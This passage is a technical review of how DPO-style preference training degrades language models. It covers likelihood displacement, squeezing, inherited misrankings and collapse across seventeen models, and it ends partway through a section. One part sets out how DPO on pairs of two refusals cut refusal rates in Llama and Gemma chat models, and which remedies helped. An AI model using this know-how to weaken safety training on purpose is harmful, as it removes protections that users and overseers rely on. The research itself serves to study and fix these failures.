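A test with one prompt and one-word answers is far from ordinary safety training. Razin and colleagues therefore ran DPO on two chat models that already refused most harmful requests, with the sole aim of making them refuse more. Instead, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, a small Google model. The drop was similar on prompts held out of training. The common tradeoff between safety and helpfulness can't explain it, because nothing in the training rewarded helpfulness.

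### Pairs made of two refusals

The prompts came from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of requests that a safe model should refuse. Razin and colleagues took its 450 basic prompts, dropped 15 that lacked human-labelled example answers, and trained on 85% of the rest, about 370 prompts. Each model generated two answers to every prompt, so it trained on its own outputs. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals were always preferred to compliant answers. When both answers were of the same type, a reward model called PairRM chose the preferred one.

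Most of the data consisted of such ties, as both answers were refusals for over 70% of the prompts. If Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused at its usual rate of 74.4% when it wrote the pairs, at most about 9% of them could have paired a refusal with a compliant answer. The other pairs taught the model to prefer one refusal to another, or one harmful answer to another.

Training lasted only about 12 updates, one pass through 370 pairs in batches of 32, with a beta of 0.1. Razin and colleagues tried five learning rates for each model and kept the largest one that reduced the loss by the end of training. For both models this was 5 × 10⁻⁶, which is five times the highest rate in the SimPO experiments, and a lower rate might have done less damage.

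Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost 55% of its refusals and Gemma-2B-IT lost 32%, although the chosen responses lost more log-probability in Gemma-2B-IT (59 nats on average, against 48). So the size of the displacement didn't predict which model would lose more refusals. The results also don't show that Llama is more fragile, because each model was trained on pairs of responses it had generated.

### From a preferred refusal to a harmful answer

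One training prompt asked for an email to recruit retired women into a pyramid scheme. Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused in both of its sampled answers, each ending with an offer to help with something else, but after DPO it wrote the email.

The mechanism is probably the same one that made "Yes" more likely after training on "No" over "Never". Two refusals of the same harmful request have a lot in common, so lowering the probability of the rejected one can also lower the probability of the chosen one and of other similarly worded refusals. Some of the lost probability can then go to compliance, the main alternative to refusal.

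Most of the displacement may still have been benign, moving probability from one refusal to another. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the log-probability of the chosen refusals fell by 48 nats on average, equivalent to dividing a probability by more than 10²⁰, but refusals of any kind became only about 2.2 times rarer.

The explanation also doesn't account for one result. Razin and colleagues trained the models separately on the pairs with two refusals and on the pairs with two compliant answers, and refusal rates fell in both cases. If probability simply moved from the chosen answer to its opposite, training on two compliant answers should have produced more refusals. The models might have learned to comply because PairRM ranked the more helpful of two harmful answers higher, but breaking ties at random gave similar results on the full dataset.

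This way of building pairs becomes riskier as a model becomes safer. If a model refuses 95% of harmful requests and its two answers are independent, about 90% of its pairs will contain two refusals. Developers who train in rounds, sampling new pairs from the latest model each time, could run into this problem even if the first round went well.

### Adding an SFT term or removing pairs

Razin and colleagues compared two remedies. The first adds an SFT term to the loss, which rewards the model for keeping the chosen response likely:

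$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\lambda\log\pi(y^{+}\mid x)$$

The constant λ sets the strength of the SFT term. In the earlier example, the chosen and rejected gradients had squared lengths of 4 and 9 and an overlap of 5. With a beta of 0.1, the first DPO update changes the chosen log-probability by 0.05 × (4 − 5) = −0.05, leaving out the learning rate. An SFT term with a λ of 0.1 adds 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, so the chosen response becomes more likely. But the term also adds 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 to the rejected log-probability, which DPO alone would have lowered by 0.2, so the rejected response becomes more likely too.

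The second remedy keeps only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores. Pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer tended to score lower than pairs with two refusals or two compliant answers, so the filter favours the pairs that can teach the model to refuse rather than comply.

For comparison, Razin and colleagues also trained on "gold" pairs for the same prompts. In each pair, the chosen response was a refusal and the rejected one complied. A varied set of other models wrote the responses, and people labelled them. The table gives the average change in the log-probability of the chosen responses, in nats.

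| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO, filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the SFT term |
| DPO, gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |

Filtering produced higher refusal rates than adding the SFT term, even though the chosen responses still lost a great deal of probability with filtering and gained probability with the SFT term. One possible reason is that the SFT term raises the probability of every chosen response, including harmful ones from pairs in which both responses comply. The SFT term produced fewer refusals even though Razin and colleagues tuned it, trying three values of λ for each model and keeping the one that gave the most refusals on the training prompts. The results were similar with IPO, where the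 chosen responses lost 73.4 nats in Gemma-2B-IT and 65.9 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct without a remedy.

The case for filtering is weakened by the small amount of data, since 5% of 370 pairs is only about 18, little more than half a batch. The filtered runs therefore involved far less training than the others, which alone could have preserved some refusals. The comparisons didn't include a run on 18 randomly chosen pairs, which would have separated the effect of filtering from that of less training. But less training can't easily explain why refusals increased. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs also worked, and beyond that refusal rates fell again.

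The gold pairs are good evidence that DPO can train on these prompts without destroying refusals, although those runs used a learning rate five times lower. *Suan* (2026), a paper on safety training, attributes the drop in the probability of chosen responses to a form of gradient shared by most losses of this kind. That gradient makes the drop possible, but the same loss raised the probability of chosen responses when the pairs were clearly distinct. *Suan* also describes datasets that record whether each response is safe, and a developer could use those labels to find pairs in which both responses are refusals without computing CHES scores.

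The evidence that an SFT term protects the chosen responses is incomplete. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), a study of skills lost during length-normalized DPO, included such a term in the loss, and the chosen responses kept most of their probability. But the study had no run without the term, so the responses might have kept their probability anyway.

### Refusal training that worked

Razin and colleagues don't argue that DPO always has this effect on safety, and other developers have used it to make models refuse more. In *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment* (2025), using DPO to train a model towards refusals and safe answers cut the success rate of attacks from 59.7% to 3.0% on a large adversarial test. The training used LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The 3.0% is for a whole system that also blocks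 some requests before they reach the model. But on a smaller test, the success rate also fell, from 30% to 10%, while the share of blocked requests stayed the same.

*DOG-DPO* (2026) reports that models resisted attacks better after DPO on 30,000 selected safety pairs. A model that refuses everything would also resist attacks, so the evaluation included MMLU and 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The paper attributes the improvement to better safety rather than indiscriminate refusal.

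*MCP Safety Training* (2025) had less success with attacks disguised as harmless requests to use software tools. Before training, none of the small chat models it tested, including versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, had a strict refusal rate above 25%. DPO on 4,410 pairs left enough room for improvement that the paper turned to another method. After DPO, the average refusal rate was still almost four times the strict one. A model can thus have a fairly high average refusal rate and still comply with the same attack on another attempt. A single refusal rate, like the 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, would not show this.

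These studies use different models, prompts and preference pairs from the Llama experiment, so none of them replicates it. They do make it unlikely that safety training with DPO usually lowers refusal rates. A typical safety dataset has many more prompts than the 370 in the Llama experiment, mixes them with ordinary questions, and often contrasts a refusal with a harmful answer. Nobody has established how many pairs in which both responses are refusals such a dataset can contain before refusal rates fall.

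The way a developer builds preference pairs can largely determine whether the two responses differ. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), which describes a small language model, compares two sources for the chosen refusals. People could write them, or a system prompt could make the SFT model write its own. The developers chose the second. In the first scheme, the rejected response was the SFT model's ordinary answer. If the second scheme also uses that answer, the pairs should be distinct when the model would normally comply. On prompts the model already refuses, both responses would again be refusals, this time in the model's own style.

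### Refusals lost to helpfulness data

A model can also stop refusing harmful requests after training on preference data unrelated to safety. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) trained several versions of OLMo-2-1B that differed only in the last 500 million tokens of pretraining. One version finished on ordinary web text and another on safety text, which contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of them. Every version then went through the same SFT, which taught it to refuse, and the same DPO on 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs (beta 0.1, learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁷).

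After SFT, the web version refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety version 88.2%. They also scored about the same on tests of knowledge and instruction following. DPO then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points for the web version and 24.0 for the safety version. The gap was widest on XSTest-unsafe, a set of 200 unsafe prompts, where the rates fell by 51.9 and 35.7 points. With no extra pretraining, the drop averaged 37.8 points across the three tests.

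This comparison is much closer to the fair test of fragility described earlier than the one between Llama and Gemma, because the data, loss function and settings were the same for both versions. It shows that two checkpoints can look alike after SFT and still differ in how much safety they lose during DPO. The safety text had to come last to protect the model. When Lu and colleagues gave two models the same web and safety text in opposite orders, the one that got safety text last lost 34.8 points on XSTest-unsafe, and the one that got it first lost 50.7. Mathematical text and a different selection of web text gave no such protection. Pythia-1B, a model from another family, lost 25.3 points after web text and 10.5 after safety text, though its two versions were less evenly matched before DPO.

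Lu and colleagues did not find the mechanism. DPO changed the weights of both OLMo versions by almost the same amount, and measuring the internal direction associated with refusal did not clearly distinguish them. The effect isn't specific to DPO. Using reinforcement learning to teach the models to find greatest common divisors also reduced refusals, by 16.9 points in the web version and 6.1 in the safety version.

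The safety version also refused more harmless requests, and classifier scores for the harm in the models' answers showed at most a weak difference between the two versions. The safety version's advantage also depended on how early in training the safety text came. The main experiment branched off after 49 billion tokens of pretraining, when 500 million tokens were about 1% of the model's training data so far. At 504 billion tokens, the advantage had shrunk to 3.0 points, less than the variation between runs. At about 4 trillion tokens it was roughly half a point, and the web version still refused 84.7% of the XSTest-unsafe prompts after DPO.

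## Responses the starting model would rarely write

The two chat models that lost their refusals had trained on answers they wrote themselves, so damage doesn't require off-policy data. But public preference datasets are nearly always off-policy for the model being trained, and they include some answers that a given starting checkpoint would almost never write. Lowering the probability of such answers can have the side effect of steadily raising the probability of whatever the model already tended to write.

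### The squeezing effect

Suppose a model gives four possible next tokens, A to D, probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and the rejected response continues with D. Training pushes D down by changing the tokens' scores before the softmax. A gradient step of size one changes the score z of token i by

$$\Delta z_i=p_i-\mathbf{1}[i=y]$$

where p is a token's probability and the last term is 1 for the rejected token y and 0 for the others. The score of D falls by 0.99. Every other score rises by that token's own probability, so A, already the favourite, gets the largest boost.

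| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| After pushing down D | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.002 |
| After pushing down A instead | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.012 |

Pushing down D raised A's probability by 0.10, even though D had only 0.01 to lose. Almost all of the gain came from B and C, which training never targeted. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect. When training pushes down A instead, the probability A loses goes to all three other tokens, as one would expect. A response sampled from the model consists largely of tokens that are likely under the model, so rejecting it resembles pushing down A. Rejecting an off-policy response can resemble pushing down D, because the response may contain tokens that are very unlikely under the model.

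For a small step, the log-probability of any token other than the rejected one changes in proportion to

$$p_i+p_y-\sum_j p_j^2$$

A token therefore gains only if its probability exceeds the sum of squares minus the rejected token's probability. If D is rejected, that threshold is 0.538 − 0.01 = 0.528, and only A exceeds it. If A is rejected, the threshold is negative, so every other token gains. The sum of squares is large when the model is confident, so squeezing is strongest when a confident model is trained against a token that is already very unlikely.

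Ren and Sutherland prove that, in a simplified model where only the output matrix changes, the rejected token's probability always falls and that of the most likely other token always rises. They also simulated a choice among 50 classes and pushed down one with a probability of about 0.00001. The top class became more likely, while three others that had been fairly likely fell sharply. The effect was clearer with 1,000 classes, and language models usually choose among more than 50,000 tokens.

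DPO doesn't guard against this at the outset, because it gives every pair the same initial weight, whether or not the model would ever write the rejected answer. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images and text, calls rejected answers that the model already handles well "easy negatives". It argues that DPO often keeps pushing too hard against these answers even when the loss on the pair is small. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces squeezing to the shape of the loss. Pushing against rejected answers makes the model's prediction errors grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most steeply. The paper's remedy, sharpness-aware minimization, computes each update from a nearby point where the loss is higher, which favours flatter regions.

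As long as the two responses share the same preceding text, the push towards the chosen response and the push against the rejected one cancel for every token except the chosen and rejected ones. Squeezing can therefore begin only after the responses diverge, so it can't explain the one-word experiments with "No" and "Never". Those depended on changes in the hidden state, which Ren and Sutherland hold fixed in their proof. They leave the interaction between the two pushes to future work, so nobody can yet use the theory to predict how much squeezing a given pair will cause.

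### Where the probability went in small models

Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in four Pythia models (410 million to 2.8 billion parameters) and two Qwen1.5 models (0.5 and 1.8 billion). They trained the models on 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback or from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. For 500 of the prompts, they also tracked responses outside the pairs, including rephrasings of both answers in the pair, answers to other questions and scrambled words. All of these responses lost probability under DPO, much faster than under SFT with similar settings.

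To find where the missing probability went, they fed the model each chosen response and recorded the log-probability of the model's top-ranked token at every position. The total rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs (passes through the data). For comparison, SFT raised the log-probability of the chosen responses themselves from −130 to −90. The model was putting much more probability on its top-ranked tokens, as the squeezing effect predicts.

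This measurement follows the dataset's text, so it can't show what the model would write by itself. Ren and Sutherland argue that sharper predictions make repeated phrases more likely. They show examples of such output but don't report how often it occurred. Eight epochs of DPO is also a lot, since many recipes use only one. Squeezing also doesn't explain every generation collapse, because some pretrained models end up repeating tokens that were initially very unlikely.

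The tracked responses lost probability fastest after the longest SFT, in a comparison of zero, one and ten epochs before DPO with the same learning rate throughout. Long training on the chosen responses makes a model more confident and eventually lowers the probability of the rejected ones, and both changes strengthen squeezing. A developer who extends SFT to get a better starting checkpoint may therefore make it more sensitive to DPO.

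### Fine-tuning on both responses first

If DPO degrades a model because the rejected responses are too unlikely, a developer could make them more likely before DPO. Ren and Sutherland tried this on the pretrained Qwen1.5-1.8B. They trained one version with two epochs of SFT on the chosen responses alone and another with two epochs on both the chosen and rejected responses, then applied identical DPO to each. The table shows how often two judge models preferred the version whose SFT included the rejected responses.

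| Epochs of DPO | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

Training the model on bad answers before DPO made it slightly worse at first but better after DPO. The other tracked responses also lost probability more slowly, and the model's most likely tokens ended up less dominant. The size of the benefit varied by judge, and with Claude as the judge there was almost none at two epochs. The comparisons left out degenerate answers, which were less common with this method, so the win rates may understate its advantage.

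Adding the rejected responses also doubled the SFT data, and no run controlled for that. However, more SFT is unlikely to explain the weaker squeezing, since longer SFT on the chosen responses alone had made the squeezing worse.

After four epochs of DPO, the model fine-tuned the ordinary way, only on chosen responses, also beat its own SFT checkpoint in 67% of comparisons judged by GPT-3.5 Turbo and 64% of those judged by Claude, even though nearly everything Ren and Sutherland tracked was losing probability.

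### What the data must cover

Squeezing concerns individual updates. Separate theoretical results describe where training can end up, which depends on the responses in the dataset. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* proves in general what the earlier example with three possible answers suggested. As long as the responses in the data keep their relative probabilities, the remaining probability can be distributed among other responses in any way without raising the DPO loss.

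Reinforcement learning from human feedback doesn't have this gap in theory, because its penalty applies to whatever the model writes during training. DPO would have the same protection only if its data covered everything the model could write.

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compares DPO with PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for training on preferences. Every solution that PPO can reach with a learned reward also minimizes the DPO loss, but so do some solutions that PPO would rule out. In the paper's small synthetic test, DPO raised the probability of answers outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the paper's DPO model had a pass rate of 0%.

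They also tested whether a closer match between the reference model and the data would help. The model's safety rate was 71.8% with further SFT towards the preference data before DPO, and 55.4% without it. The extra SFT may have taught the model safer answers directly, so the whole gain can't be attributed to a better reference. The result still supports the original DPO recipe's advice to fine-tune on the chosen responses when the reference model didn't write the data, but the experiments with one and ten epochs of SFT suggest a limit to that advice.

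A more thorough solution is to collect new answers from the model as it improves. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* recommends running DPO in rounds, each with new responses and the latest model as the reference. In its simplified model of alignment, good responses give a stronger training signal when they appear more often. In the paper's experiments, one training step on a single pair raised the probability of the chosen answer and of a similar answer outside the data. After one step on many pairs, many chosen answers became less likely, which the paper attributes partly to overlaps in meaning between responses.

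*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis behind the squeezing effect to GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes new responses at every iteration. It introduces a score for predicting which tokens would cause harmful updates if the model trained on them. The need for such a score suggests that fresh sampling does not remove all harmful updates.

### Wrong rankings inherited from the reference model

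A mismatch can also leave the model preferring the wrong answer. Let c be the number of nats by which the reference model favours the rejected response over the chosen one. Chen and colleagues prove that the trained model ranks the pair correctly if and only if

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}\le-\log\sigma(\beta c)$$

If the starting model gives the rejected response a log-probability c nats higher than the preferred one, training must shift the difference by c nats before the two are equally likely. The table shows the loss at that point, and the weight DPO still puts on the pair, for a beta of 0.1.

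| Reference favours the rejected answer by | Loss needed for a correct ranking | Weight on the update |
|---|---|---|
| 0 nats | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 10 nats | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| 30 nats | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| 50 nats | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |

If the reference model favours the rejected answer by 50 nats, the loss can fall by 98% from its starting value while the model being trained still ranks the rejected answer higher. By then the pair has almost no influence on training. A 50-nat gap is not extreme for long answers, since a quarter of a nat per token adds up to that over 200 tokens.

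Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's preference comparisons and tracked 1,000 training pairs. In Pythia 2.8B, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially wrong rankings when validation loss was lowest. Rankings improved substantially only long after the model began to overfit. Prior SFT on the chosen responses barely raised ranking accuracy, which makes sense because SFT doesn't train on the rejected ones. The hardest pairs to correct tended to be much longer than the easy ones.

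An inherited error of this kind is a failure to learn and doesn't necessarily make the model worse. It matters for fragility because the loss makes the model appear to have learned a badly matched dataset well. If a developer responds by training longer or lowering beta, the model can also move much further from its reference on every other pair.

### The same maths pairs in two models

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) make the most direct comparison of likely and unlikely data, in *3D-Properties*. They trained Baichuan2-13B and Baichuan2-33B, two bilingual Chinese-English models that share pretraining and SFT data, on pairs of solutions to maths problems. The 33B model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and GPT-4 picked the best as the chosen solution and the worst as the rejected one, which produced 5,826 pairs. Other versions of the data replaced the chosen solutions with the dataset's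 own, the rejected solutions with ones from Qwen1.5-7B, or both. Each run lasted one epoch, with a beta of 0.1.

The table shows the percentage of answers that GPT-4 gave full marks. MATH\* is a test set from the same source as the training problems, and SuperCLUE-Math is a separate test.

| Chosen / rejected answers from | 13B, MATH\* | 13B, SuperCLUE | 33B, MATH\* | 33B, SuperCLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
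| Before DPO | 6.0 | 46.3 | 25.7 | 79.5 |
| 33B / 33B | 7.9 | 52.8 | 29.9 | 80.2 |
| Dataset / 33B | 4.8 | 47.9 | 29.2 | 72.2 |
| 33B / Qwen | 4.3 | 41.2 | 28.2 | 74.8 |
| Dataset / Qwen | 3.2 | 39.5 | 28.6 | 80.2 |

(The paper also gives combined scores, but its averages weight the two tests differently for the two models, so the separate scores are safer to compare.)

Pairs written entirely by the 33B model gave the best or joint best result in every column. The 13B model's results also fit the squeezing effect well. Its scores on both tests fell when Qwen wrote the rejected answers, and fell furthest when neither answer came from a Baichuan model. The 33B model's results don't fit, because its worst score on SuperCLUE-Math came from rejecting its own answers in favour of the dataset's solutions, and it improved slightly on both tests when both answers came from outside.

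Training on the best-performing data made the chosen answers slightly less likely in both models. The other three kinds of data made them more likely, even in the runs where scores fell. With two outside answers, for example, the 13B model's average log-probability per token for the chosen solutions rose from −1.75 to −1.66, while its score on MATH\* nearly halved. A developer who monitored only likelihood displacement would therefore have flagged only the best-performing dataset.

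Yan and colleagues instead point to the rejected answers, which lost probability most slowly under the best data. But this doesn't explain how the other three datasets ranked. In the 13B model, the rejected answers lost the most probability when they came from the 33B model and the chosen answers came from the dataset, yet this combination was the least harmful of the three.

The paper's theoretical explanation is also weaker than it looks, because it relies on an imbalance that arises from measuring raw probabilities. The DPO gradient with respect to the rejected response's probability is larger than the gradient for the chosen one by the ratio of the two probabilities. If the chosen response has a probability of 0.2 and the rejected one 0.001, the factor is 200, and it grows without limit as the rejected response's probability approaches zero. But the gradients with respect to the two log-probabilities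 are equal in size, and the paper's appendix finds that the gradients on individual token scores are also similar.

The paper also argues that lost probability spreads at random over unseen responses, whereas the squeezing effect moves it to the tokens that were already most likely. Its evidence for random spread comes from a toy network with four prompts and ten responses. Only two of those responses were missing from the data, which is too few to tell whether the probability spread out or concentrated.

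One of these datasets also shows the ranking problem. Before DPO, the 33B model assigned the dataset's correct solutions an average log-probability of −1.43 nats per token and its own rejected answers −0.35. After DPO, the values were −1.27 and −0.43. Training closed only about a fifth of the gap, so on average the model still assigned its own rejected answers a much higher probability per token than the correct solutions.

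Yan and colleagues also tried a beta of 0.08 for the rejected response and 0.1 for the chosen one, which resembles a DPO-Shift factor of 0.8. Scores were 0.2 points higher on MATH\* and 1.0 point higher on SuperCLUE-Math than with ordinary DPO, but differences this small could be due to chance in tests of this size.

### Whether unlikely data explains fragile models

This suggests that one recipe may help some models and harm others because the same dataset is ordinary text for one checkpoint and very unlikely text for another. Training would then do more harm to the second. The best evidence is the pairs with two outside answers. Their log-probability averaged about −1.7 nats per token in the 13B model, which got worse, and about −1.2 in the 33B model, which didn't.

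But the two models also differ in size and mathematical ability, and the rest of the experiment doesn't follow the pattern. The pairs written by the 33B model were much less likely under the 13B model (−0.92 nats per token for the chosen answers, against −0.36), yet the 13B model improved on both tests. It gained 6.5 points on SuperCLUE-Math, while the 33B model gained only 0.7, though the 33B model had less room to improve.

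The right measure of mismatch is also unclear. A weaker model gives lower probabilities to nearly all text, so a low value may reflect the model more than the data. Comparing the dataset's solutions with each model's own answers would correct for this. For the 33B model, which coped well, the dataset's solutions were about 0.9 nats per token less likely than its own chosen answers, so they were a poor match by this measure. The same comparison isn't possible for the 13B model because Yan and colleagues reused the 33B model's answers for it.

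Ren and Sutherland compared more models and found no difference between them that would support this explanation. Their probability curves had similar shapes in Pythia models of several sizes and in Qwen1.5-0.5B, although the same responses started at different log-probabilities in each. They did not compare the quality of the models' answers, so one model could still have deteriorated more than another. Chen and colleagues also measured three models, but their threshold predicts which preference pairs a model will fail to learn, not whether its writing will break down.

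The source of the preference data clearly affects the outcome within a single model, but the evidence that data likelihood explains why some models are more fragile than others comes from one comparison between two checkpoints. A better test would be to train several models of similar ability on the same pairs, after measuring how much less likely the responses in those pairs are under each model than the model's own answers.

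## Seventeen pretrained models trained with one loss

Two Baichuan models were too few to show why some checkpoints break and others don't. In *ECHO*, Li and colleagues trained 17 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on the same preference data with the same loss. Fourteen collapsed, though after very different amounts of training. The paper calls all 17 base models, but one, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, is a finished chat model. Each model went straight into preference training without an SFT stage.

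### Ranked lists of driving decisions

The data were 5,383 lists, each ranking four responses to a driving situation by how severe their physical consequences would be. The lists come from Tsukada Lab's *Multi-PrefDrive* (2025), a dataset of 148,080 sequences for teaching a language model to drive a simulated car. Its rejected actions include aggressive, inattentive and overcautious driving.

*Safety-Aligned Vision-Language-Action Models via Plackett-Luce Preference Learning with NLL Regularization* (Li, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes a related dataset of such rankings from the same laboratory. Each chosen action comes from a simulator's expert driver, and rules turn it into worse ones. At a red light, for example, slowing down without stopping counts as a medium risk, and driving through at full speed as a critical one. A LLaMA-7B driving model trained on 51,124 of these lists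 with a DPO-style loss scored 55.87 in simulation, compared with 53.74 for the SFT baseline, so this kind of data doesn't ruin a model by itself.

The loss in *ECHO* uses a length-normalized score, s, and no reference model. For four responses ranked from best (1) to worst (4), the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{k=1}^{3}\log\frac{e^{\beta s_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{4}e^{\beta s_j}}$$

The sum compares the best response with the three below it, the second with the two below it, and the third with the last. The worst response therefore loses all three of its comparisons. In the main Llama-2-7B run, lower-ranked responses lost more probability. With only two responses, the formula becomes the SimPO loss without its target margin.

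Beta was 0.12 for ordinary driving scenes, which made up about two thirds of the lists, and 0.18 to 0.40 for the rest. These values are well below SimPO's usual 2.0 to 2.5. For a single pair with a beta of 0.12, the weight on an update falls to 0.007 only when the margin reaches about 42 nats per token, so this loss keeps changing the model at much larger margins than usual.

Most runs trained LoRA adapters with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 32. Three passes through the lists took 504 steps, which Li and colleagues call the base budget, or 1×. Longer runs lasted three or six times as many steps, each with its own learning-rate schedule, so a 3× run does not continue the 1× run.

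The test for collapse compared each trained model's next-token probabilities with the original model's on some rejected responses. At each position, it added up the probability that tokens had lost and measured how much of it went to a single token. If one token took more than half, this was called a vocabulary well. A run counted as collapsed if it had a well, or if most of its samples repeated text, were almost empty or cycled through the forms of one word.

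### When each model collapsed

The table shows the shortest run in which each model collapsed, or the longest run for each model that did not. The third column gives the share of lost probability that went to one token.

| Model | Collapsed at | Share to one token | Degenerate samples | Winning token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1× | 89.4% | 96.0% | `textt` |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 1× | 95.1% | 100% | `/*****/` |
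| Llama-3.1-8B | 1× | 87.6% | 18.3% | `.scalablytyped` |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3× | 93.9% | 99.3% | An East Asian script fragment |
| OLMo-3-7B | 3× | 93.8% | 96.0% | A quotation mark and four line breaks |
| OLMo-2-7B | 6× | 89.6% | 21.0% | `contador` |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Not by 6× | 43.7% | 10.7% | None |
| Gemma-2-2B | Not by 3× | 0.4% | 4.7% | None |
| Phi-3-mini | Not by 3× | 18.4% | 15.7% | None |

Of the other eight models, LLaMA-1-7B, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B collapsed at 1×, Qwen2.5-14B at 3×, and TinyLlama-1.1B and the three smallest Qwen2.5 models at 6×. Only Llama-3.2-3B completed a 6× run without collapsing. Gemma-2-2B and Phi-3-mini were not run at 6×, and 39% of Phi-3-mini's samples at 3× already kept repeating the word "speed".

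The models counted as collapsed include Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, which each had a well but visibly repeated in fewer than a quarter of their samples. If the criterion had required most samples to break down, the count would be 11 of 17. That stricter count may miss real damage, because a standard repetition test can miss a well. Some wells appear only after the visible answer ends, and others produce text that keeps changing, such as an endless file path.

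Samples from Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-9B cycled through forms of "collision" and "crash" rather than repeating a single token. In Gemma-2-9B, this happened in 11 of the 12 saved samples, even though the chosen responses had become slightly more likely, by 0.62 nats. A model can therefore collapse without likelihood displacement, and a developer who monitored only the chosen log-probability would have missed the collapse in Gemma-2-9B.

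### A shift shared by good and bad answers

Li and colleagues compared the final hidden states before and after training at each position t of a rejected response, and split the change into two parts:

$$h_t-h_t^{\mathrm{base}}=\bar b+r_t$$

The vector b̄ is the average change over all positions and over a set of rejected responses, normally 80, so it is one fixed vector for the whole model. The residual r_t is the rest of the change at position t. b̄ is called the common-mode offset. In electronics, a common-mode signal appears equally on two wires, so a device that measures only the difference between them doesn't register it.

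Training moved nearly all responses in nearly the same direction, so the average offset describes individual responses well. In six runs, Li and colleagues computed a separate offset for each of 900 rejected responses and compared it with the overall average. The median cosine was above 0.97 in every run, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Cosines between offsets computed from chosen and from rejected responses ranged from 0.83 to 0.996.

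*MetaSteer* (2026) also approximates the effect of DPO as one fixed direction added to the hidden state. For a pair of single tokens, the gap widens fastest along the chosen-minus-rejected direction from the one-word experiments. The common-mode offset, by contrast, had a cosine of at most 0.16 with the chosen-minus-rejected direction for whole responses in the four collapsing runs that Li and colleagues checked, so it does little to distinguish good answers from bad ones.

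A ranking loss barely registers such an offset because of how the softmax works. If w_v is the output vector of token v, adding b̄ to the hidden state changes the log-probability of the response's next token y by

$$\langle w_y,\bar b\rangle-\log\sum_v p_v\,e^{\langle w_v,\bar b\rangle}$$

where p_v is the probability of v before the shift. The sum runs over the whole vocabulary and doesn't depend on which token the response contains. Suppose a stray token starts with a probability of e⁻²⁰, about two in a billion, and the offset raises its score by 30 nats while leaving all other scores alone. The sum is then about 1 + e¹⁰, and every other token loses 10 nats. If this happens at every position, the chosen and rejected responses both lose 10 nats per token and the margin stays the same, as in the earlier example of an intruding token.

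The real offsets behaved much like this. When Li and colleagues added the offset from the main driving run to the original Llama-2-7B, the scores of the chosen responses fell by 65.1 nats per token and those of the rejected responses by 65.2. Random vectors of the same length changed the scores by only about half a nat. Across the four collapsing runs, the offset lowered both scores by 15 to 65 nats per token and changed the margin in an average list by 0.2 to 2.7.

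This explains why the loss does little to stop the offset, but not fully why the offset grows. It grows partly because of the gradient entanglement described by Yuan and colleagues, in which an update meant for one response also affects others. Ordinary fine-tuning produces an offset too. Llama-2-7B trained only to imitate the best driving responses developed one of length 56, compared with 92 in the main ranking run, and its direction was nearly the same for chosen and rejected responses (cosine 0.99). But that offset raised no token's score by more than 3.4 nats. The ranking loss seems to matter mainly because it turns the offset towards particular tokens and makes it longer.

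### Base gap, gain and dose

An offset changes what the model writes only if it lifts a token past the one the original model preferred. Three quantities describe how close a token is to that point:

- The base gap, m, is how far the original model's top token scores above the candidate token at a given position.
- The gain, g, is how much the offset raises the candidate's score relative to that top token.
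- The dose, D = g/m, is the gain as a fraction of the gap.

If the gap is 20 nats, a gain of 15 nats gives a dose of 0.75 and the candidate is still less probable than the other token, while a gain of 25 nats gives a dose of 1.25 and makes the candidate more probable. The last column below shows how probability would be split if these were the only two tokens.

| Gain, with a gap of 20 nats | Dose | Candidate's share |
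|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.005% |
| 15 | 0.75 | 0.7% |
| 20 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 25 | 1.25 | 99.3% |

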